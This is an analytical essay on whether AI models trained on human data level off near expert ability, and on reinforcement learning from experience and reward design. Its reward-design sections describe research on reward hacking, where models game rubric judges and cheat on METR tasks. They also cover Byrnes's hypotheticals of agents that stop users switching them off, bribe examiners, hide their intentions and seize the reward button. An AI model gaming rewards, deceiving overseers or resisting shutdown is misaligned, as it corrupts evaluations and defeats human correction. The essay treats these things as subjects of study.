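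Forecasting falls between persuasion and mathematics because people can't score a forecast when it is made, but they can once the outcome is known. A model that only copied published forecasts might do no better than a good average of the forecasters, while one that learned from the outcomes could do better, as the weather models did. A forecasting tournament is a harder test than the neuroscience one in which Luo and colleagues' models beat researchers, because the entrants practise forecasting and must put a probability on an event that hasn't happened, rather than choose between two written results.

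The evidence for a limit is stronger in open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar result. Two cases are very few, and the original authors, who were both the human baseline and the judges, may have favoured their own approach. Still, the agents could do the work that running the code can check but not the work that takes judgement.

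Other evidence about ordinary work supports the same conclusion. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of programming tasks a model can complete by how long they take a human programmer. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the figures as 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, four minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 (OpenAI's first reasoning model), three hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The last estimate is very uncertain, ranging from five to 66 hours. Lee points out that such tasks are well defined and easy to check, whereas people at work often have to find out what needs doing and may disagree afterwards about whether someone did it well.

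Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this difference matters a great deal, using data that OpenAI and Google have released on their own staff's use of AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's models completed 80% of the time inside the company grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. He thinks the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening.

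That is the best evidence that something is holding models back outside checkable tasks, but progress can be slower than a steep forecast without levelling off. METR's measure is also a poor test of the ceiling claim, because it is based on tasks that a programmer can do. A model could go from tasks that take a programmer a day to ones that take a year without exceeding a good programmer's ability.

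A shortage of written examples could also explain the weakness in research and office work. A scientist's paper leaves out most of the dead ends and changes of mind behind it, so a model has little of that process to imitate. This would leave models below the experts, at a level that depends on what people wrote down. Under the ceiling claim, models would instead catch up with the experts and then stall.

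### Whether progress has slowed

A general ceiling should also slow the overall pace of improvement. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks on a single scale. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, and that growth in METR's task lengths sped up by 40% that October. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested for a speed-up by fitting different curves to past results and comparing how well each predicted results left out of the fitting. It found strong evidence of a speed-up on three of the four measures. The apparent cause was reasoning models, which developers train with a lot of reinforcement learning.

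Progress in Anthropic's models sped up later. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* summarises a METR investigation, which found that capabilities have been advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025 (range 1.3 to three times). METR thinks most of that increase probably comes from AI systems doing AI research. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread dating from 2024, proposes a simpler cause, which is that Anthropic may have begun large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI. On this account, the 2024 speed-up was almost entirely OpenAI's, and each company seems to have roughly doubled its pace once, at different times.

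Both explanations conflict with a general slowdown near expert level. But if nostalgebraist is right, progress sped up because developers added learning from results, as Silver and Sutton had advised.

### Pretraining on its own

Base models have had no reinforcement learning, so their progress comes closer to showing what human data can do alone. OpenAI's log-perplexity figures are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began settling open mathematics problems. This means the typical probability of the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

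*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), METR's analysis of these figures, fits two straight lines to the log-perplexity of 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast. Getting from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years at the first rate and would take just under one year at the second.

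OpenAI does not appear to be near the lowest possible loss. This alone doesn't refute the ceiling claim, which is about ability. In the chess position, a lower loss made the first machine a closer copy of the players, blunders included. The evidence connecting loss with ability comes from what the models could do at each loss. OpenAI acknowledges that it was not clear beforehand that particular abilities would appear at particular losses. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a blunter comment from Yudkowsky in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*: "Not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted it.

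#### The flat years

Mowshowitz points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from training after pretraining. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, sees the whole series as evidence that the scaling laws have not broken down, and the 2026 figures support him. Someone who had seen only the figures up to late 2025 could reasonably have agreed with Sutton and LeCun that they had. The flat years may have had more to do with OpenAI than with the limits of text. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) says it is widely known that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining. Around March 2026, OpenAI combined two years of delayed research in a model code-named Spud, then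 began larger training runs on previously unused computing power.

OpenAI similarly attributes the steep fall mostly to long-term investment in research and computing, and to a lesser extent to automation, though it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. If a backlog explains the fall, the sevenfold figure exaggerates the underlying change. A drop of 0.15 over the roughly three and a half years from GPT-4's release to autumn 2026 averages about 0.04 a year, twice METR's earlier rate.

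#### How far to trust the measurement

OpenAI measured every model on a fixed sample of its own code, which the models had not trained on. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that such scores are hard to compare across companies, which train on different mixtures of data. The mixture can also change within one company, and Raschka mentions choosing how much code to include as a routine way to improve pretraining. A model trained on more code would predict OpenAI's code better, even if it had learned nothing more about medicine or history.

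The sample is also small, as OpenAI admits. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it is possible.

He also mentions a concern about *tokenizers*, the programs that cut text into tokens. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the figures may not correct for this. Suppose the old tokenizer cuts a file into 300 tokens and the new one cuts it into 270. If both models have a loss of 0.90 nats per token, the older model's total loss on the file is 270 nats and the newer one's is 243. The newer model predicts the file 10% better, but its loss per token is the same. An uncorrected change of this kind would make the flat years look flatter than they were, but it wouldn't explain the steep fall two years later.

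### Which training produced the results

In response to OpenAI's figures, Anthropic published the loss curve for its own models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that comes next, which can change a model a great deal.

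IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the exchange, gives the scores he compared, which come from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 and o3 to reason. The score rose 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, although the loss barely changed. GPT-4.5, which did not have this training, had a clearly lower loss but scored only 10 points above GPT-4o. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 at almost identical losses. Kaplan is concerned about safety because a limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

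The table shows that a low loss or a high score reveals little about the ceiling claim when developers change both kinds of training. During the flat years, reinforcement learning clearly added most of the measured ability at OpenAI, although it may have drawn out abilities the base models already showed occasionally, as Yue and colleagues found in smaller models. In 2026 the base models also improved quickly. When a model with a loss of 0.76 settles an open problem, or Claude helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the system has learned in both ways, so the result can't refute a claim about human data alone or confirm that experience was necessary.

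Even base models may no longer learn only from human data. DeepSeek's base model, for example, learned partly from web pages containing answers by OpenAI's models. As systems trained with reinforcement learning produce more of the web, a new base model can learn by imitation what an older system learned from experience.

A developer could separate the effects of pretraining and reinforcement learning by testing an older base model with a loss of about 0.90 and a newer one with a loss of 0.76, each before and after the same reinforcement learning. All four systems would attempt the same open problems with the same amount of computing, and Lean would check the proofs.

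| | No reinforcement learning | Same reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Base model at 0.90 | Human data, weaker predictor | Does experience make up for weaker pretraining? |
| Base model at 0.76 | Can prediction alone find something new? | Do the gains depend on both? |

If the newer base model proved new theorems without reinforcement learning, that would be strong evidence against the claim that language models level off near expert ability. If the older model did as well as the newer one after the same training, their success would be mostly due to reinforcement learning.

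OpenAI's groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems came only after the company moved to the model at 0.76, which suggests that better pretraining mattered. But the newer model's training after pretraining probably differed too, so this is only partial evidence, not the controlled comparison in the table.

The test would work better with short unproved lemmas and many attempts at each, because small error rates add up over many steps and failure at a long proof would reveal little about what a base model knows. The newer base model would also need pretraining text from before language models wrote much of the web. Otherwise, its success might come from other systems' reinforcement learning. This restriction would also exclude recent human writing, and a developer would have to pay for a separate large training run. Comparing the base models that OpenAI and Anthropic already have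 would be much cheaper.

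## Where rewards come from when no program can check the answer

Lean can check a proof and a test suite can check a program, but no program can check whether medical advice, a business strategy or a research idea is good. To train a model on such work with reinforcement learning, developers need a *proxy*, a number that usually goes up when the work gets better. Training raises this number, but the work improves only while the two rise together. When the number rises without the work improving, the model can earn more reward for worse work, which researchers call reward hacking or reward gaming. Benjamin Van Roy's *Reward Learning* (2025) compares this to King Midas, who lost his food and his daughter after wishing that everything he touched would turn to gold.

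### Models of human ratings

Chat assistants usually get a proxy reward, the score from a reward model trained on people's comparisons of responses. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, note that reward models of this kind need large numbers of comparisons and tend to pick up on superficial features such as length and formatting.

Suppose that among the answers people compared, the longer ones were usually better, so the reward model gives one point for every hundred words. If this score is *r* and an answer's real usefulness is *r* − *r*²/10, a 300-word answer scores 3 and has a usefulness of 2.1, while a 500-word answer scores 5 and has a usefulness of 2.5. A 1,000-word answer scores 10, but its usefulness is zero because nobody can find the answer in all that text. The reward model's scores fit the answers people had compared, but training pushed the assistant towards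 answers unlike any of them.

An earlier study by Gao and colleagues measured this effect in learned reward models. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study found true quality rises, peaks and then declines as training against the reward model continues. Developers can't tell from the reward model's own score where the peak is, so they can't use that score to decide when to stop.

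### Rubrics marked by another model

A rubric breaks the quality of an answer into parts that are easier to judge. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each question, working from a reference answer, and label each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. A second model then judged the answers. In one version of the method, the reward is the weighted share of the criteria that an answer meets, with weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls.

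Suppose someone asks about chest pain, and the rubric has one criterion of each kind. A good answer tells the person to call an ambulance (essential), asks whether the pain spreads (important), explains what tests a hospital would run (optional) and doesn't suggest waiting until morning (pitfall). An answer that leaves out only the question about spreading earns 2.2 of 2.9 points, or 0.76, and one that leaves out only the ambulance earns 0.66. In the version that worked better, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one grade from 1 to 10, so it can let the missing ambulance decide the grade.

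Gunjal and colleagues compared several ways of training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They tested it on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark that scores answers against rubrics written by physicians.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Reward from a judge's 1–10 rating | 23.9% |
| The same, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
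| Rubrics a model wrote without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics a model wrote from reference answers | 35.9% |

Imitating the experts did worst. But the test also uses rubrics, which gives rubric training an advantage. In the main experiments, the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, both assigned the training rewards and scored the test. The result on GPQA, the multiple-choice science test, is more convincing because its answers are fixed, but the gain is smaller. Training on rubrics beat training on direct ratings by up to 7% in relative terms. Human knowledge still mattered, since models trained on rubrics written without reference answers scored about four points lower.

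Rubrics can also help where a program can check the final answer, because that check doesn't cover the reasoning. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which combining rubric rewards with rewards from program checks did better than using either alone.

#### How models game a rubric

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much of the improvement from rubric training is real. They trained a model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had three stronger models grade the same answers, without using those grades in training. At regular intervals, they measured the share of criteria newly credited by the judge that all three stronger models rejected. This share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Most of the improvement the judge credited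 late in training was therefore false by the stronger models' standard.

The most common mistake was to credit an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, such as one that gave a drug's dose but not the warning that should go with it. With a stronger judge, the panel rejected only 15% to 28% of the new credits, and the share didn't grow. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge kept improving to the end.

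A better judge didn't fix faults in the rubrics themselves. Strong judges with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but strong judges without it preferred the answers the model gave before this training. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect this happened because the rubrics mostly listed things an answer should contain, so an answer that made more claims met more criteria. A rubric can also leave out something essential. *RubricArmor* (2026) shows cases where a poor answer earned full reward under a model-written rubric.

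Yang and colleagues saw the same separation when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions. The score from the judge used in training climbed to 72%, but the score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. They think a fixed rubric is easy to exploit. If every rubric rewards answers that are "well-organized", a model can earn that credit by opening every answer with a bulleted summary, whatever the answer contains.

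Their remedy is to ignore a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so no single trick earns reward every time. Late in training, this raised the stronger judge's score by up to 7 points in science and 2 in medicine. It slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak in the ordinary run, and 18.0 and 16.4 points in the two runs that ignored some criteria.

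The stronger judges in these studies were also language models. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their panel agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another. But *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that any bias in the judge, such as favoring long or flattering answers, becomes part of the reward, and that nobody can observe an answer's true quality directly.

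These results support Silver and Sutton's objection to raters judging an answer before anyone has seen its consequences, though here the judges are models instead of human raters. They also show that a better judge raises the limit.

### Signals from use, instruments and curiosity

Silver and Sutton list dozens of possible sources of grounded reward, including profit, exam results, energy consumption, crop yields and "likes". A thumbs-up for a cake recipe is a grounded reward only if the user clicks it after eating the cake, not after just reading the recipe.

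Many products already record whether people accept a suggestion, come back the next day or cancel. These signals are noisy but plentiful. If people accept 30% of one version's suggestions and 32% of another's, a standard statistical test needs about 8,400 users of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A popular product could collect that many responses in hours. But acceptance only measures what people liked at the time. AI systems can already be more persuasive than human experts, so a model could raise its acceptance rate by becoming more convincing without giving better advice.

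Persuasive answers can sway a human judge more easily than a measurement. Silver and Sutton suggest rewarding an agent that designs materials according to the strength a simulator measures. They also list data-centre cooling among the tasks reinforcement learning has mastered, citing a 2016 DeepMind announcement of a 40% cut in Google's cooling bill. Energy use works well as the basis for a reward there because a meter records it, and using less is close to what the company wants. Strength is a less complete goal for a new material, since an agent rewarded for strength alone could propose something too toxic or expensive to manufacture. Silver and Sutton accept that reinforcement learning didn't make the leap from simulated problems with one precise reward to open-ended problems with many ill-defined rewards.

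An agent can also earn reward for learning. When Patel asked what a general agent's reward function would be, Sutton said it was arbitrary. For a chess player it is winning, and for a squirrel it might be getting nuts. He thought the agent should also be rewarded for understanding its environment better.

One way to build such a component is to reward the agent when its world model improves. If its prediction error in an unfamiliar building falls from 2.0 to 1.5, it earns 0.5. Watching a screen of random static earns nothing, because the error stays at 2.0 however long the agent watches. If the agent were rewarded for the error itself, as a measure of surprise, it could earn the most by never looking away from the static.

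The model in *Absolute Zero* improved by setting itself puzzles, but it could check each one by running it, so it didn't need a reward for work that no program can check. A curiosity reward also has to be combined with another reward, because it doesn't depend on whether the knowledge an agent gains would be useful to anyone.

### The fitness assistant

Silver and Sutton recognise that an agent that pursues a single signal wouldn't do whatever its users want, so they propose that a neural network calculate the reward. The network would take in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and combine the signals to suit the user's goal. If the user asks for help to "improve my fitness", the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps. If the user wants to learn Spanish, it might be an exam result.

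The user would also say how satisfied they were, and the developers would use this feedback to fine-tune the reward network. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation at two levels, in which the agent learns from the plentiful signals and the reward network learns from the scarce user feedback. They expect this to let a small amount of human data guide a large amount of learning from experience.

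Suppose the network starts by adding one point per thousand steps and one per hour of sleep, and subtracting one for every two beats per minute of resting heart rate above 60. The user's resting heart rate is 70, so at first she loses five points under every plan. The assistant learns to recommend long late-night walks, which earn more points than a moderate plan, and after two weeks she reports that she is exhausted. Training then changes the network to give half a point per thousand steps and two points per hour of sleep.

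| Plan | Steps | Sleep (hours) | Reward at first | Reward after her feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate exercise | 8,000 | 7 | 10 | 13 |
| Late-night walks | 14,000 | 5 | 14 | 12 |
| Tracker on a paint shaker | 40,000 | 7 | 42 | 29 |

The feedback worked for the first two plans, because the moderate one now earns more. The third plan comes from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who points out that an agent could earn reward for steps by attaching the user's tracker to a paint shaker. She would soon notice that, but she might not notice if the assistant recommended a tracker that overcounts, or steered her towards a common type of blood-pressure drug that slows the heart without making anyone fitter. Her numbers would improve, and she might report being delighted.

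A reward based on a real consequence can still be based on the wrong one. Grounding rewards in consequences avoids relying on a rater who doesn't know what will work, but the number of steps someone takes is still an imperfect measure of fitness. Silver and Sutton say that people set goals for one another in a similar way, and adjust them when someone games the system. They add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

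The essay *Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026) objects that their chapter doesn't explain the hardest parts: which observations should become rewards, which signal should take priority when two conflict, and how the network could adapt without the agent exploiting it. I chose the weights in the table, but a real network would have to learn them from a few complaints by someone who may not know why she is tired.

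### Whether one number is enough

Silver and Sutton also mention a bolder idea from *Reward is Enough*, their 2021 paper with Satinder Singh and Doina Precup. It proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities can emerge from maximising reward, because a simple goal in a complex world requires many skills. To get as many nuts as possible, a squirrel has to find them, remember where it buried them, climb, and avoid being eaten.

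The hypothesis that maximising reward is sufficient for intelligence does not imply that doing so is necessary, so someone could accept it and still expect imitation to produce general intelligence. The hypothesis also allows the reward to come from human feedback, so it gives no reason to prefer heart rates to human ratings as a source of reward.

A reply, *Scalar reward is not enough*, disputes that the reward can be a single number (a scalar). One reason to doubt this is that people often want several things at once. Suppose a patient with chronic pain can choose among three treatments. The first scores 10 for pain relief and 0 for alertness, the second scores 0 and 10, and the third scores 4 for both. Most people would pick the third. But if the reward is a weighted average of the two scores, then whatever the weights, one of the first two treatments scores at least 5 and the third scores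 only 4.

This is an objection to weighted averages more than to single-number rewards. If the reward is the lower of the two scores, the balanced treatment gets a reward of 4 and the others get 0. Silver and Sutton's reward network could learn such a rule, since a neural network can combine signals in almost any way. But it would have to learn from the patient's feedback that she wants a balance, which is harder than learning two weights.

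*Experience Is More Than Reward* argues that reducing feedback to a number can discard most of the information in it. When a program fails a test, the reward shows only that something is wrong. An error message may show where, and a colleague may explain why and what rule to follow instead. The essay also argues that an agent should be able to investigate feedback by asking questions, looking for missing evidence and trying again.

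Sutton would agree with part of this, since he expects an agent's world model to learn from everything it observes, including error messages. The essay still disagrees with him about teaching. It argues that a colleague's explanation lets an agent use what other people have learned, and that even an agent more intelligent than any human would benefit from this.

### Rewards that come late

In business strategy and research, results may also take years to arrive. Patel gave the example of a founder who works on a start-up for ten years before selling it for a billion dollars. It is hard to tell from one payment at the end which of several thousand decisions helped.

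Sutton's answer was the value function. Like the driver behind the truck, the founder can learn from changes in her own predictions, and a rise in her expectation of success immediately rewards the step that caused it. She might give her company a 5% chance of success at the start, then raise her estimate to 8% when she signs a large customer, lower it to 6% when an engineer leaves, and raise it to 20% when sales take off and to 100% when she sells.

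The changes are +3, −2, +14 and +80, which add up to 95, the difference between the final outcome and her first estimate. If the company had failed after the engineer left, the changes would have been +3, −2 and −6, which add up to −5. The changes always add up to this difference when the only reward comes at the end and later rewards aren't discounted. A value function therefore spreads the final reward over the steps that led to it without adding any reward.

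This depends on knowing that a large customer is worth three percentage points. A chess program learns such values from millions of games, but a founder might start three companies in her life. She can learn them faster from the history of other people's companies, which mostly records what happened to them. The chess program Allie learned to predict winners from that kind of record. Sutton's own method could therefore make good use of human data when rewards are delayed. But a record of companies has the same weakness as the hospital notes, because good founders may win large customers and also succeed for other reasons.

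Sutton prefers that machines share experience with one another. A child has to learn about the world from the beginning, but a digital agent could learn once and pass on what it knows by copying, which he thinks would matter much more than learning from people. A thousand copies could each run a company and pool the results. He also warns that an agent that takes another's knowledge directly into its own mind could be changed or taken over by it.

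### Byrnes's objection

Byrnes, in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will come more from reinforcement learning agents than from language models, but he thinks their proposal would produce agents that don't care whether people live or die.

He first asks which actions would earn a very capable agent the most reward. The fitness assistant could earn the most by forcing the user to exercise and stopping her from turning it off. An agent trying to teach her Spanish over five years could copy itself, steal money to pay for tutors, and bribe whoever runs the exam. He then considers the reward network. On his reading of the proposal, a person presses a "good" or "bad" button, and each press adjusts the weights on perhaps a hundred signals. He calls the set of possible combinations "a 100-dimensional snake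 pit", because choosing among them doesn't help if every one would lead a capable agent to do something terrible.

David Silver had discussed a similar worry on DeepMind's podcast, the thought experiment in which an AI system told to make paperclips covers the world with them. Silver said that if the system's overall goal were human well-being, it would notice people's distress when it made too many paperclips and would change what it was optimising. He added that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research. Byrnes answers that a system rewarded for signs of happiness could force people to show them.

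Developers already deal with reward gaming by watching what an agent does, changing the reward and training again. Byrnes expects this to work for a long time and then fail, because a sufficiently good planner would anticipate the correction and hide its intentions. He later illustrated the difficulty in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) with a penalty for lying, which in practice is a penalty for getting caught lying, because a reward function can only punish the lies it detects.

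His explanation of why today's assistants usually seem kind matters to the dispute about human data. A pretrained model picks up the habits of the people who wrote its text, including decency, while an agent that learned almost everything from reward would not. If he is right, human data supplies both a good starting level of skill and ordinary human behaviour that nobody knows how to write into a reward.

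#### Replies

Silver and Sutton argue in their chapter that an agent that learns from experience could be safer in some ways than a fixed system, because it could notice that its behaviour was upsetting people and change it. *Experience Is More Than Reward* replies that the same awareness could teach an agent when people are watching and what to hide. In a talk that Byrnes quotes, Sutton asked why people are already worried about AI systems that "don't even exist yet". Byrnes answers that Sutton readily predicts what such agents will be able to do by reasoning about their algorithms, and can reason about their motives in the same way.

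A commenter on Byrnes's post made a more practical objection. If agents game their rewards, they will write papers that look good but are wrong and programs that pass tests but don't work, so developers will have to solve the problem before agents become very capable. AlphaZero avoided the problem only because board games give a player almost no way to cheat.

Byrnes replied that a person could hold a reward button and press it only after confirming the result, for instance once a billion dollars had arrived and a waiting period had passed. An agent that could learn from such rare rewards could be very useful, but it could also obey only until it was able to seize the button. The commenter thought that in many fields checking work is much easier than doing it, so human oversight would be more effective than Byrnes allows. Byrnes doubted this for safety research, where experts have argued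 for years over which ideas are right.

Recent evidence fits neither of them neatly. In the same discussion, in 2025, Byrnes expected companies to correct the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 very soon and without new ideas, but models were evidently still cheating in June 2026. That month, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task it can complete, at either 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated. Cheating hadn't stopped models from becoming more capable, though, since even 11 hours is far longer than o1's 40 minutes. The gap between the two estimates also shows that gaming can make developers' measurements of their models unreliable.

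Another reply is that rewards no longer have to be crude. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes expects severe reward gaming to return with a new generation of agents because their reward functions will be written in code, not natural language. But Gunjal and colleagues used natural-language rubrics in their experiments, and a commenter on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* notes that developers already train language models on written principles that another model interprets. Such a principle could forbid coercing the user. The rubric experiments show that models still find gaps in written rules, though the gap they found let them pad their answers, which is much less serious than bribing an examiner. Those models were also small and could act only by writing text.

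Another commenter on the same essay doubts that any single reward would stay safe under heavy optimisation, and treats the reward as one safety tool among several, along with pretraining, limits on what the agent can do, and methods for inspecting its reasoning. On that view, pretraining on human data could be part of the safety case even for a system that learns mostly from experience.

People show that a learner can resist at least some of these temptations. A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested that a mathematician would probably refuse a drug that made her feel she had solved the Riemann hypothesis. Byrnes partly attributes such cases to the difference between reward and value. Many people avoid addictive drugs that would feel good because they predict that addiction would be bad, and some take medicine to block the pleasure. This is only partly reassuring for designers, since an agent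 that overrides its reward for good reasons could also override it for bad ones. Byrnes also thinks the brain's reward function includes social drives, such as a wish to be liked and admired, and that these are why most people care about others. He has been trying for years to work out how those drives operate, and says that nobody yet knows how to give them to a machine.

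## What human cultural learning shows

People are the only example of general intelligence we can study, so both sides appeal to how people learn. Sutton told Patel that infants learn by trying things and seeing what happens, and that "there's no basic animal learning process called imitation". In his view, animals learn to predict events and to control them by trial and error, without being given examples of the right action. He called language "a small veneer on the surface" and said that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

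Patel answered with an argument from Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist who studies how culture evolves. An Arctic hunter has to make bait, find a seal, kill it and prepare the meat safely, and no one could work out all those steps alone. Earlier generations discovered them over a very long time, so a young hunter has to copy his elders before he can improve on their methods. Sutton accepted this account, but he called such learning "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning".

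### Newborns

When Patel said that children begin by imitating, Sutton asked about the first six months. The best-known evidence that imitation starts at birth comes from a 1977 study by Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore. *Enactivism and neonatal imitation* describes one of their experiments, in which an adult stuck out her tongue, opened her mouth or pushed out her lips in front of infants aged 12 to 17 days. Judges who didn't know which gesture each infant had seen then watched videos and ranked the gestures by how likely the infant was to be imitating them. Meltzoff and Moore concluded that newborns can imitate.

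Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues (2016), in *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans*, tested 106 infants at one, three, six and nine weeks of age. They showed each infant nine gestures and sounds and two moving objects, such as a spoon poking through a tube. If infants imitate, they should stick out their tongues more often when an adult does so than when they see or hear anything else. These infants did so about as often when the adult opened her mouth, smiled or looked sad. By the same test, they did not imitate any of the nine gestures and sounds.

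The earlier findings may have resulted from too few comparisons. When Oostenbroek and colleagues compared the tongue gesture only with the open mouth, the infants seemed to imitate at one week and at nine weeks. When they compared it with the smile instead, the effect disappeared. They suggest that imitation may begin around six to eight months.

Meltzoff's team re-analysed the same data and reported that the infants did imitate the tongue gesture. *Positive evidence for neonatal imitation* adds that most studies that found no imitation had tested infants more than a week old. Age can't explain this disagreement, because the infants Meltzoff and Moore tested were also more than a week old. *Individual differences in neonatal "imitation" fail to predict early social cognitive behaviour* (2020) calls the re-analysis statistically liberal. So newborns copy at most one gesture, and Sutton is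 probably right about the first months of life.

He also pointed out that, at any age, people imitating others often know only the result they want and have to discover the actions that produce it. A child hears her mother say "ball" and says "ba". Nobody shows her how to move her tongue, so she has to find the right movements by trial. A language model has an easier task, because its training text contains the exact token it should have produced.

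### Copying steps that do nothing

By the age of three, children copy more faithfully than seems sensible. In Horner and Whiten (2005), *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, an adult used a stick to get a reward out of a box. She first poked the stick into a hole in the top, where a barrier kept it from reaching the reward, then opened a door in the front and pulled the reward out. She did this with an opaque box and with a transparent one, which let an observer see that the first step did nothing.

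Twelve young chimpanzees and 16 children aged three and four watched and then tried both boxes. The table gives the median share of stick insertions into the useless hole.

| | Opaque box | Clear box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees who started with the opaque box | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees who started with the clear box | 8% | 0% |
| Children who started with the opaque box | 71% | 80% |
| Children who started with the clear box | 80% | 75% |

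The chimpanzees copied the useless step when they couldn't see what it did, and mostly dropped it when they could. The children copied it either way, although the experimenter had told them to do whatever they thought necessary and had left the room.

Horner and Whiten call the chimpanzees' approach to the clear box *emulation*, which means reproducing a result without copying the method. Emulation is close to what Sutton says animals do. Even with the opaque box, the chimpanzees may have learned mainly where to put the stick, since poking sticks into holes comes naturally to them. But they also tended to lift or slide the door open, depending on which they had seen, which suggests they copied some of the action too.

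The children were less efficient, but copying every step makes sense when people can't tell which ones matter. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* cites Henrich's example of manioc, a root that can release cyanide. People pass on a long process for preparing it without understanding the reasons for various steps. Because the harm from badly prepared manioc can build up slowly, a cook who relied on trial and error might drop a step, see no ill effects for a long time, and wrongly conclude that it was unnecessary. Copying the whole process would protect her from that mistake.

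But children don't copy everything. Horner and Whiten mention an earlier experiment in which three-year-olds left out a wrong step after the demonstrator had said "Oops". They suspect that the children in their own experiment copied the useless step partly because the adult had repeated it three times and seemed to do it on purpose.

### Songbirds

Songbirds are the clearest exception to Sutton's claim about animals. A young zebra finch memorises an adult's song and then practises for weeks until its own song resembles it. A finch that never hears an adult develops an abnormal song. The adult's song provides the target, and the bird learns the movements that produce it by singing and listening to itself, much as a child learns to say a word.

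This is a specialised ability, and birds don't necessarily copy well in other tasks. In *Environmental harshness does not affect the propensity for social learning*, great tits watched another bird solve a foraging task. They became more likely to approach and handle the task, but picked the correct option no more often than chance. The study suggests they may have needed more demonstrations, or trials of their own, to learn the solution.

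The evidence from animals therefore mostly supports Sutton, but his conclusion about squirrels doesn't follow directly. Even if he is right that people share most of their learning mechanisms with squirrels, copying could still account for most of what people achieve with them. Humans learned to build semiconductors and chimpanzees did not, although the chimpanzees handled the clear box more sensibly than the children did.

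### When copying pays

The weakness of copying is that someone has to find things out first. The anthropologist Alan Rogers modeled this in 1988, and his result is known as Rogers's paradox.

Suppose that knowing a good place to fish is worth 10 points and finding one yourself uses up 4, so an explorer always ends up with 6. A copier loses no points searching and fishes wherever a randomly chosen member of the previous generation fished. In each generation there is a 20% chance that the fish move and the old place becomes worthless. The first copier copies an explorer, so she is right 80% of the time and averages 8 points. As copying spreads, more people copy other copiers, whose information is older. When 62.5% of people copy, a copier is right only 60% of the time and averages 6 points, the same as an explorer.

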